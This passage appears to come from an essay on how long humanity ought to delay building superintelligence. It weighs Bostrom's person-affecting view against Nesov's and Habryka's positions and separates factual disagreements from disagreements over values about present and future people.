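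Longer healthy lives would help more people than freezing would. One commenter complains that Bostrom models many rates of progress in safety research but never estimates how likely medicine is to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that medical advances would justify a longer wait, but says progress has been slow so far. He hopes AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he takes as another reason to pause late. He says that if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach.

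### Facts and interests

People who agree on every fact can still disagree about how long to wait. Nesov expects people to survive and live well on a small share of the cosmos. Bostrom counts a launch as a catastrophe only to the extent that people die, and he thinks existing people might gain even from a misaligned superintelligence if it let them live. Someone who shares Nesov's odds but counts only the people alive today would therefore consider the small share a success. If the 20% risk of extinction fell by a tenth each year, that person should wait about 8 months. Someone who shares the same odds but wants humanity to have the galaxies starts with a 2% chance of success and should be willing to wait 1,000 years.

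Two people who both count the whole future can disagree purely about facts. If one puts humanity's present chance at 2% and the other at 50%, they may disagree about waiting 1,000 years, though both would accept a 50-year wait that raised the chance to 80%. Evidence could narrow their disagreement, which is about how AIs will behave, how fast safety will improve, how dangerous the world is without AGI and whether a pause can hold. Whether medicine or cryonics could keep people alive through the wait is also a factual question.

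Evidence alone cannot settle how much people who do not yet exist should count, whether the worst-off deserve extra weight, or whether a few people may gamble with everyone's lives without their consent. It can partly settle how much living people's wishes for their descendants should affect the pace of building AGI. One forum commenter argues that people care mainly about themselves and their families, and cites falling birth rates and a survey in which respondents did not find extinction uniquely bad. Habryka thinks people care strongly about humanity's future. Better surveys could show who is right, but not whether those wishes should outweigh the chance of a longer life.

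Premise 7 is therefore true for anyone who counts the whole future and thinks humanity's present odds are poor. But if only people now alive count, waiting 1,000 years would lose nearly everything, unless medicine could keep them alive that long or cryonics could preserve them. Someone who gives weight to both present and future people might reasonably want to wait years or decades, much longer than the companies plan to wait but much shorter than Nesov would accept.
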